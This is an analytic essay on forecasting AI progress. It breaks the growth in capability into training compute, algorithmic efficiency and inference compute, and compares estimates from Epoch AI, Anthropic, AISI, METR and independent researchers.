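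OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If half of that went to research, and final runs still took 10% of the research half, they cost about $800 million. The same proportions would put $2.5 billion of the $50 billion planned for 2026 into final runs. At 20% of research spending, final runs would cost $5 billion. At 3%, they would cost $750 million, slightly less than in 2025, even though the total budget would have tripled.

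Training compute can therefore rise or fall through reallocation alone. A developer that raised the share of its compute used for final training runs from 10% to 40% would quadruple the compute in those runs without adding chips, which equals nearly a year of growth at the historical rate. Raising the share from 10% to 100% would give a tenfold increase, or about 19 months of trend growth, but no developer would stop all its experiments to get it. Reallocation can also hide growth in total compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though both came out in 2025, when the company's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled.

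That capacity can itself be split into electrical power and compute per watt, which is the most useful division for a forecaster worried about electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. Its electrical power grew about 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, and the remaining factor of 1.8 came from more compute per watt.

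AI companies' total compute spending has recently grown faster than the 2.4x a year for individual training runs. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at 3x a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so their growth rate can't simply replace the 2.4x in a forecast of training runs. If a company's spending grows 4x a year while the cost of its final runs grows 2.4x, the share going to those runs falls by 40% a year.

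Anthropic's spending may also overstate its compute. It spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly about twice that in the second. During this period it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium. When a company pays extra to get chips quickly, its spending grows faster than its compute.

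Outsiders have mostly had to infer these allocations from financial reports and leaks. That could change, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures the company has begun to share publicly. Regular releases of this data would let forecasters measure this driver directly.

### Which models belong on the line

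The estimated slope also depends on which models the analyst includes. In an earlier study of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3x a year from 2010, but that growth slowed around 2018. The estimated growth rate after that depended heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems that learned the board game Go largely by playing against themselves. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data.

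Both came out in 2017, shortly before the slowdown, and both were far above the other models of their time. Including them raises the early part of the trend and makes later growth look slower. The shape of the fitted line matters as well. It can bend in 2018 while staying connected, or it can also jump to a new level. Combining these choices gives four estimates of growth after the break:

| Data | Line with a bend | Line with a bend and a jump |
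| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo models included | 3.3x | 4.4x |
| AlphaGo models excluded | 4.2x | 4.8x |

Training compute would grow about 400-fold in five years at the lowest rate and about 2,600-fold at the highest. Statistical tests don't settle which rate is right, because the line with a jump fits better when the AlphaGo models are included and the connected line fits slightly better when they are excluded. Epoch AI preferred 4.2x a year because it considered the two AlphaGo models atypical of modern machine learning. That was sensible at the time, but it seems less so now that reinforcement learning, which uses large amounts of compute to generate training data, is a standard part of building a language model.

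Even the size of the outliers is uncertain. Epoch AI's cost data list AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of the figure for GNMT, a Google translation model from 2016. A model trained with so little compute could not have distorted the frontier trend. The figure might be this low because it counts only the updates to the network and leaves out the simulated games.

Language models show a different sample effect. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models overall, because they started small and caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds around 2020. Among the ten largest language models at each date, growth after mid-2020 was about 5x a year, with a wide interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Extending the 9.5x rate for two years would give 90-fold growth, compared with 25-fold at the 5x rate, because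 it assumes that the catch-up growth would continue.

Other choices make less difference. In the decomposition since 2018, using the five largest models at each date instead of the ten largest raises the share of growth attributed to the number of chips from 40% to 48%. This may mean that the largest runs depended more on adding chips, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences between the two samples. The more serious problem for recent years is that developers have stopped disclosing the necessary figures, so Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025.

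### When the most capable models are not the largest

Anthropic filled part of that gap on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier of capability. The totals include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

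The disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Grok 4's rate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $30 million buys 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic also said then that future models would be much bigger, which makes the low figures for 2026 more surprising.

Extending Grok 4's compute from July 2025 at 4.2x a year gives about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run of November 2026, at least 34 times what most of the year's Claude models used. The trend in the largest runs may still hold, since other developers may have kept up with it, but the gap shows that compute for the most capable models can grow at a different rate. A Claude model released in the middle of 2026 with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4, equivalent to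 growth of about 1.6x a year, compared with 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" is consistent with more compute for the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest. Fable 5.2 holds the ECI record, so the size of the most capable public model is still unknown. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 series, and he revised that down after the disclosure. His guess counted 8-bit operations, which a chip performs faster than 16-bit ones (4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips, by his figure), so two runs with the same FLOP total can need quite different amounts of chip time.

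McCandlish's figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing efficient. But he also used them to support lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a change he expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to make that argument, so his figures are easier to believe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training loss on the same day. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. He also writes that most of the growth in capability now comes from algorithmic progress, and that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of capability than loss. He thinks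 a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no restraint on the pace of its research. These remarks appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Anthropic's budget supports this. The company's compute spending of $40 billion a year comes to about $110 million a day, and at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, or roughly one day of that spending.

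The compute of the largest run is therefore a poor proxy for the compute behind the best model, and forecasters need a separate series for each. A capability forecast also needs the developer's research budget. If the training compute of models that set capability records has grown by only 1.6x a year, almost all of the growth in their effective compute came from algorithmic efficiency. An error in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency would then distort the forecast far more than an error in the number of chips.

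## Estimating algorithmic efficiency

The gain in algorithmic efficiency over a year is the compute that last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model, divided by the compute this year's model actually used. Only the second number comes from a real training run. Developers don't use 10²⁶ FLOP to train models with outdated methods just to see how well they perform, so the first number has to come from an estimated curve relating compute to capability.

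A developer can estimate that curve by training a series of smaller models with the old methods. Outsiders have to infer it from released models, and they need each model's training compute, release date and a measure of its capability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. In a 2026 guide for Epoch AI, Anson Ho sorts the public estimates into two groups. Those in the first are based on lines drawn through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute, and those in the second are based on a statistical model fitted to all the data.

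### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried both approaches with capability scores estimated from 38 benchmarks, using the framework behind the ECI. On the paper's own scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best score has risen by about 0.55 a year. The line-drawing method has four steps:

1. Choose a narrow band of scores, such as 0.8 to 1.1.
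2. Find the first model in the band whose training compute is known.
3. Among later models in the band, keep each one that used less compute than any model before it.
4. If at least three models remain, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly reduction in compute.

Ten bands gave reductions from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The bands from 1.3 to 1.6 and from 1.4 to 1.7 share two-thirds of their range, yet one gives 300x and the other 10x. Part of the problem is that even a narrow band covers a large difference in compute. By the paper's main estimate of how capability rises with compute, 0.3 points corresponds to about a sixfold increase, so a model at the bottom of a band can look far more efficient than one at the top. Ho and colleagues (2025) call the method quite unreliable and keep it in an appendix.

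Errors in the compute estimates also tend to inflate the estimated rate of efficiency progress. If an analyst underestimates a later model's compute, that model can set a false efficiency record, which steepens the trend line. An overestimate usually just drops the model from the line.

Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing two models can go badly wrong, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 show. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A 5x reduction every month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. If the same two models had come out six months apart, the estimate would have been 25x a year. The factor of five probably reflects the difference between xAI and OpenAI more than anything researchers discovered that month.

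Longer lines with more models reduce this effect but don't remove it. Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis, included in Epoch AI's survey of estimates, used the same method. It found a median of 16x a year, but one of its lines gave 30,000x. Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

### Fitting compute, date and capability together

The statistical approach uses more of the data but has to assume a formula. Ho and colleagues (2024) started from a scaling law that predicts a language model's loss L from its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the amount of training data D:

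L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The other letters are constants, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the date, even when the real amounts stay fixed. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth of algorithmic efficiency. In their preferred version of the equation, fitted to 231 models, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or 64x to 1.5x a year.

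The 2025 paper uses a simpler formula, where C is the capability score and F is training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 1.50, and a model released a year later with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP scores 2.03. With the paper's average k of 0.168, compute accounts for 0.168 × ln(4) = 0.23 of the 0.53 gain. The other 0.30 is a rise in b, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6. The paper's central estimate is also 6x, because b rose by 0.297 a year among the frontier models in its data.

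The estimate of k comes from just twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The values for the separate generations range from 0.12 to 0.20. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, that range alone would change the estimated efficiency gain from about 4.5x to 12x, with the rise in b held at 0.30. The low value comes from Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain it.

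Using every model with a compute estimate raises k to 0.22 and lowers the estimate to 2.7x a year. That is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and this way of estimating k attributes the gains from both to compute. A single regression on compute and date gives 20x, although it also has difficulty separating the two effects.

Differences between developers also bias the estimate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 model assumes all developers are equally efficient on any given date. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better methods allow a developer to use less data, the estimate is too high. In a simulation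 with true progress of 45% a year, the regression found 16.5% when data and the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the bias depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP looks like an example of better methods reducing the need for data, though one company is weak evidence.

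Whitfill also compares the 2024 fit's exponent β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments that keep the methods fixed. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from 3x a year to about 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways.

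### How far apart the estimates are

The table adds an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker from the Epoch AI survey, along with Anson Ho's own best guess.

| Estimate | Method | Growth factor | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (90% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical | 3x | 2x to 40x (95% interval) |
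| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical, k from Llama models | 6x | 1x to 50x (across three generations) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Least compute at a fixed score | 10x | 2x to 400x (across ten bands) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Single regression | 20x | 7x to 40x (95% interval) |
| Scher (2025) | Least compute at a fixed score | 16x median, 20x overall guess | 2x to 200x (80% interval, for the guess) |
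| Anson Ho (2026) | Judgment, all training included | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |

The ranges measure different things, so a narrower one isn't necessarily a better estimate. For instance, the single regression's interval is fairly narrow because it includes only statistical error, not uncertainty about whether the formula is right.

Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x a year compounds to a gain of between 4x and 2,500x over two years. The range is also too wide to show whether training compute or algorithmic efficiency matters more. If training compute grows 4.2x a year, algorithmic efficiency accounts for 33% of the growth in effective compute at 2x a year, 62% at 10x and 73% at 50x.

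A direct comparison suggests a rate toward the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models to estimate that this improvement corresponds to algorithmic efficiency growing 2x to 5x a year.

### Improvements that grow with scale

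A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency every year seems too high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a roughly million-fold gain between two models whose designs are still fairly similar.

Scale-dependent improvements, whose efficiency gains grow with training compute, could account for part of the puzzle. Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for them experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations on a small Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all current language models use. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a 2x difference to the compute needed.

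The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7x improvement over an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer, but the combined changes gave only 7.9x. Published estimates for other innovations, including better datasets, raised the total to about 76x. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated 22,000x for roughly the same period.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. To match the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute, and at a lower loss it needed 29x as much. These figures come from a 2026 revision. In the first version, from November 2025, they were 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

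The team found a second scale-dependent change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Until 2022, many followed advice from OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan to put most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and the cost of getting this wrong increases with scale. Extrapolating both changes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the size of a typical notable model in 2023, gives this breakdown:

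| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of log gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla division of compute | 3.7x | 16% |
| All changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, compared with 91% in the first version. The total averages about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023.

The main weakness of the 352x estimate is that it extends a fitted curve by about five powers of ten, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the gain grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.1 in that power would change the result by a factor of about three over that range. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents, which describe how fast loss falls with compute, by 25% in either direction and found that the two changes still supply most of the gain.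 They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar pattern. On a scaled-down GPT-2, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, while published figures for the largest scale-dependent improvements range from 10x to 50x. Josephson's team didn't test the improvements at several scales, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

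### When compute growth slows

Scale dependence ties the growth of algorithmic efficiency to the growth of compute. A simple way to write this is:

growth in efficiency = g × cˢ

Here g is the yearly gain from new methods at a fixed scale, c is the yearly growth factor of training compute, and s measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. Suppose g is 1.5x, s is 0.5, and compute grows 4x a year. Efficiency then grows 1.5 × 4^0.5, or 3x, a year. A forecaster who sees only that rate might extrapolate it unchanged.

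| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Forecast with efficiency fixed at 3x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 3.0x | 12x | 12x |
| 2x | 2.1x | 4.2x | 6x |
| None | 1.5x | 1.5x | 3x |

If compute growth fell to 2x a year, the separate projection would be too high by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 2.8 after three. A forecaster therefore needs to project the two drivers together, with efficiency depending on the path assumed for compute.

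The size of the correction depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The series gains 63% in efficiency every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2x. A curve that relates compute to capability in recent Transformers already includes their advantage at larger scale, so adding an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs would count that advantage twice.

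Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months (1.9x a year) instead of every 8 months. Almost all of this slower progress comes from the switch to Transformers, which can't happen again.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that the distortion may be small in the figures AI companies use. He asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms on fixed hardware, so the rate of progress at constant compute is especially important to his question. He agrees that scale dependence inflates estimates when compute has grown a lot since the baseline. In his example, a method gives a 1.1x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x at 10²⁵, so measuring it after a long period of scaling would greatly exaggerate its value at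 the original scale.

A company probably compares each new model with what its methods from a year earlier could achieve. In Davidson's example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

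All of these numbers are invented, and Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress. Even in his example, growth of 3.3x a year compounds over five years to about four times as much as growth of 2.5x a year. But he is right that the correction depends on how much compute grew between the two sets of methods. A historical estimate that starts from LSTMs therefore needs a much larger correction than a company's yearly comparison. He asks companies to publish the tests that would settle the matter.

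Scale dependence also can't explain all of the measured progress. The models behind the 2025 estimates are almost all Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain rates of 6x to 20x. Capabilities have also kept improving while training compute, according to Epoch AI, grew little, which suggests that better data contributed.

### Better data

The definition of algorithmic efficiency includes data because observational methods can't separate better algorithms from better data. A model that reaches a given score with less compute may have learned more from the same text or trained on better text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the improvement. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic (AI-written) text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Millidge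 also thinks algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025, particularly through reinforcement learning. He notes that this also depended on data, because models had to be good enough already to earn some reward.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of better data and better training recipes. They took a public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From 2019 to 2025, better data had the same effect as a 12.0x increase in compute, and better recipes the same effect as a 3.7x increase. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

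Those two gains multiply to 44x. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, efficiency grew 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. As in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying separate gains overstates their combined effect.

The experiment may also exaggerate the role of data at the frontier. Small models benefit a lot from careful filtering because they can't absorb much, whereas large models need so much text that heavy filtering can force them to repeat it too often. Many changes to training recipes, such as those that keep large runs stable, have little benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP. However, the study could also understate the role of data because it leaves out the proprietary and synthetic data that companies spend heavily on. Evidence from larger runs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP that claims a 10x gain for its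 own dataset but finds that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another.

This split matters for forecasting because data has its own limits. Filtering selects from a finite supply of web text, so further gains depend on new human work or synthetic text, and neither necessarily grows at the same rate as compute.

### Distillation and post-training

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The apparent 33x gain in efficiency excludes the teacher's own training. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the best available teacher.

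Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to about 5x a year, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on distillation. However, developers rarely say which models they distilled, so some probably remained in the data.

Post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, is even harder to measure because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, the early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. Part of that gain comes from a different driver, because these models also use more compute when they answer.

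Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the usual figures for progress in training efficiency are misleading. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, have given less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the eight-month halving time of Ho and colleagues (2024) mostly to scale-dependent gains from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He is also skeptical of the figure of about 4x a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025, since seven years at that rate would give 16,000x. He suspects that much of that figure comes from double counting. For example, if new chips cut utilization from 60% to 40% and engineers bring it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain that an outsider has already counted as extra compute from the new chips.

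As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a reduction of roughly 600x. He suggests the following split:

| Source | Reduction in cost | Share of log reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
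| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 33% |

Only algorithms and data count as algorithmic efficiency, if that means needing fewer FLOP. Together they give 40x in seven years, or 1.7x a year, close to the 1.57x that Patel and Han measured. The split is Byrnes's guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models. But Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets a similar rate, about 1.6x a year, from public contests to train a small GPT model as fast as possible with the data and model size held fixed. Progress at small scale therefore seems to be well below the 6x to 20x estimated from recent large models. Scale-dependent gains, private data and post-training could all widen that gap, but public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

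### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates disagree partly because they measure two different things. The rate of catching up is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone has reached it. Frontier efficiency is how much more capability the leading developers can get from a given amount of compute. Comparing models at a fixed score measures the rate of catching up, which is increased by distillation, published methods and the knowledge that the goal is achievable. The comparison can also start from a model that used compute unusually inefficiently, as with Grok 4. The 6x estimate comes closer to measuring frontier efficiency because it tracks b among the models that set capability records.

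Forecasting when smaller developers will match today's best models requires the rate of catching up, while forecasting the ECI record or the longest time horizon requires frontier efficiency and a compute series for the same models. With k at 0.168, the frontier's gain of 0.55 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 26x a year. If training compute grew 4.2x a year, efficiency must have grown about 6x a year. If compute for the most capable models grew only 1.6x a year, as the figures for Claude suggest it might have, efficiency must have grown about 16x a year.

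Each pair of rates is consistent with past gains in capability, but the compute rate from one pair combined with the efficiency rate from another is not. A forecaster who combined 4.2x growth in compute with 16x growth in efficiency would project effective compute growing 67x a year, more than twice as fast as those gains imply.

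## Separating better models from more compute at run time

The early reasoning models scored higher than their predecessors partly because of better training and partly because they wrote much longer answers. A benchmark score doesn't show how much each cause contributed. If last year's model cost ten cents per question to run and this year's costs three dollars, the higher score reflects both better training and 30 times as much spending on inference.

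A curve of record scores mixes the effects of better models and more run-time compute more than most curves do, because each new record tends to cost more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year. In an extreme case cited in the paper, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

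### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and processing more tokens takes more inference compute. A model can use the extra tokens serially, in one long run that leaves time to plan, test and fix mistakes, or in parallel, through several independent attempts or several agents working at once.

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts include at least one success 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time, but someone still has to recognize the correct answer. A review of capability metrics by METR (2026) cites results for AlphaCode, a programming system that solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Without an automatic way to check answers, common methods of choosing among attempts help little more after several hundred attempts.

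McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much the usual token limits matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and let them submit answers repeatedly. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Parallel attempts helped most on question-answering and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent software environment. In one of the two test conditions, models were told whether each answer was correct, which real users often can't tell them.

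The benefit of more compute at run time varies a lot between benchmarks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget.

### Comparing models at the same cost

To separate the two causes, a forecaster needs a curve of score against spending for each model:

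1. Run both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and feedback, at several budgets.
2. Plot the score against the cost per task, with cost on a log scale.
3. Compare the models at the old model's usual spending. The difference is the shift of the curve.
4. Follow the new model's curve from there to its own usual spending. This is the movement along the curve.

With S for the score, x₀ for the old spending and x₁ for the new:

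S_new(x₁) − S_old(x₀) = [S_new(x₀) − S_old(x₀)] + [S_new(x₁) − S_new(x₀)]

The first bracket is the shift to the new model's curve, and the second is the movement along that curve. The size of each can depend on the order of the split, so a forecaster should also try moving along the old curve first and then switching models.

AISI has published enough data on cybersecurity tasks for a worked example. Performance is measured as the time horizon at an 80% success rate, and run-time compute as the maximum number of tokens per task.

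| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from more tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6x |
| Current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7x |
| Gain from a better model | 3x | 3.5x | 21x for both changes |

The larger token budget accounts for more than half of the 21-fold improvement from 40 minutes to 14 hours, measured in log terms. The exact share depends on which change is counted first. If it is the better model, the model contributes a factor of 3 and the extra tokens a factor of 7, so tokens account for 64% of the growth. If it is the extra tokens, they account for 59%.

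The token budget also affects the slope of the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate at the smaller budget, to 2.9 months. A forecaster therefore has to choose which budget to hold fixed, and should preferably report results for several.

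METR doubts that one number can usually describe the improvement from one model to the next. One number would be enough if each new model reached every score at, say, a third of the old cost, but new models seem to improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly reach at any price. METR also recommends telling agents their budget, since an agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day. Costs should include everything needed for the task, such as any experiments the agent runs.

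### Ord's estimate

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord applied this kind of split to reasoning models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had trained further to produce 3.7. He first measured how much better the reasoning model did than Sonnet 3.5 with the same number of tokens, then how much it gained from longer answers.

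| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord argues that gains of this kind are expensive to repeat because the developer or the user pays for inference every time. A $100 million training run spread over a billion tasks adds ten cents to the cost of each task, or one cent if usage grows tenfold. An answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much however many people use the model. Another 30-fold increase in length would bring the cost to about 900 times the original.

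An earlier analysis by Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg attributed about half the gain to each cause. They measured the effect of training by turning off the reasoning model's extended thinking. Ord objects that even then its answers were about twice as long as the original model's, so some of that gain came from extra tokens.

Ord's shares depend on his switching models first and lengthening the answers second. If the original model could not have used the extra tokens at all, lengthening the answers first would add nothing, and training would account for the whole gain. Averaging the two orders would then attribute 59% of the gain on MATH, 69% on GPQA Diamond and 54% on AIME to training. This assumption is too strict, because a developer could still have run the original model many times and picked the most common answer. But it shows that the gain depended on combining training with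 inference compute. Ord's order is still the right one for deciding how much improvement was available without raising the cost per task.

Evidence from more models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues analyzed GPQA Diamond results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year with cost held constant. Those rates would raise a score of 50% to 79% and 66%, respectively, after a year. Higher spending was therefore associated with nearly half of the trend.

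Among the seven record-setting models, however, controlling for cost made no difference, though the effects of cost and date are hard to separate with only seven data points. On AIME, where Ord attributes the largest share of gains to inference, record scores rose only 14% faster than scores at constant cost. Ord's percentages describe an early step to reasoning models, so forecasters shouldn't apply them to all recent progress.

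### Higher costs or longer tasks?

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt replies to Ord that inference costs can rise simply because models complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. If a model does a task twice as long for twice the price, its cost relative to a human is unchanged, so this kind of progress can continue without making AI uncompetitive. Greenblatt reserves "inference scaling" for gains from spending a larger fraction of the human cost.

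In the AISI example, raising the frontier's budget 20-fold lengthened its horizon sevenfold. If spending rises in proportion to the budget, cost relative to human time rises by a factor of 20/7, or about 2.9. Longer tasks then account for most of the extra spending in log terms, and the model's lower efficiency compared with a person accounts for the rest.

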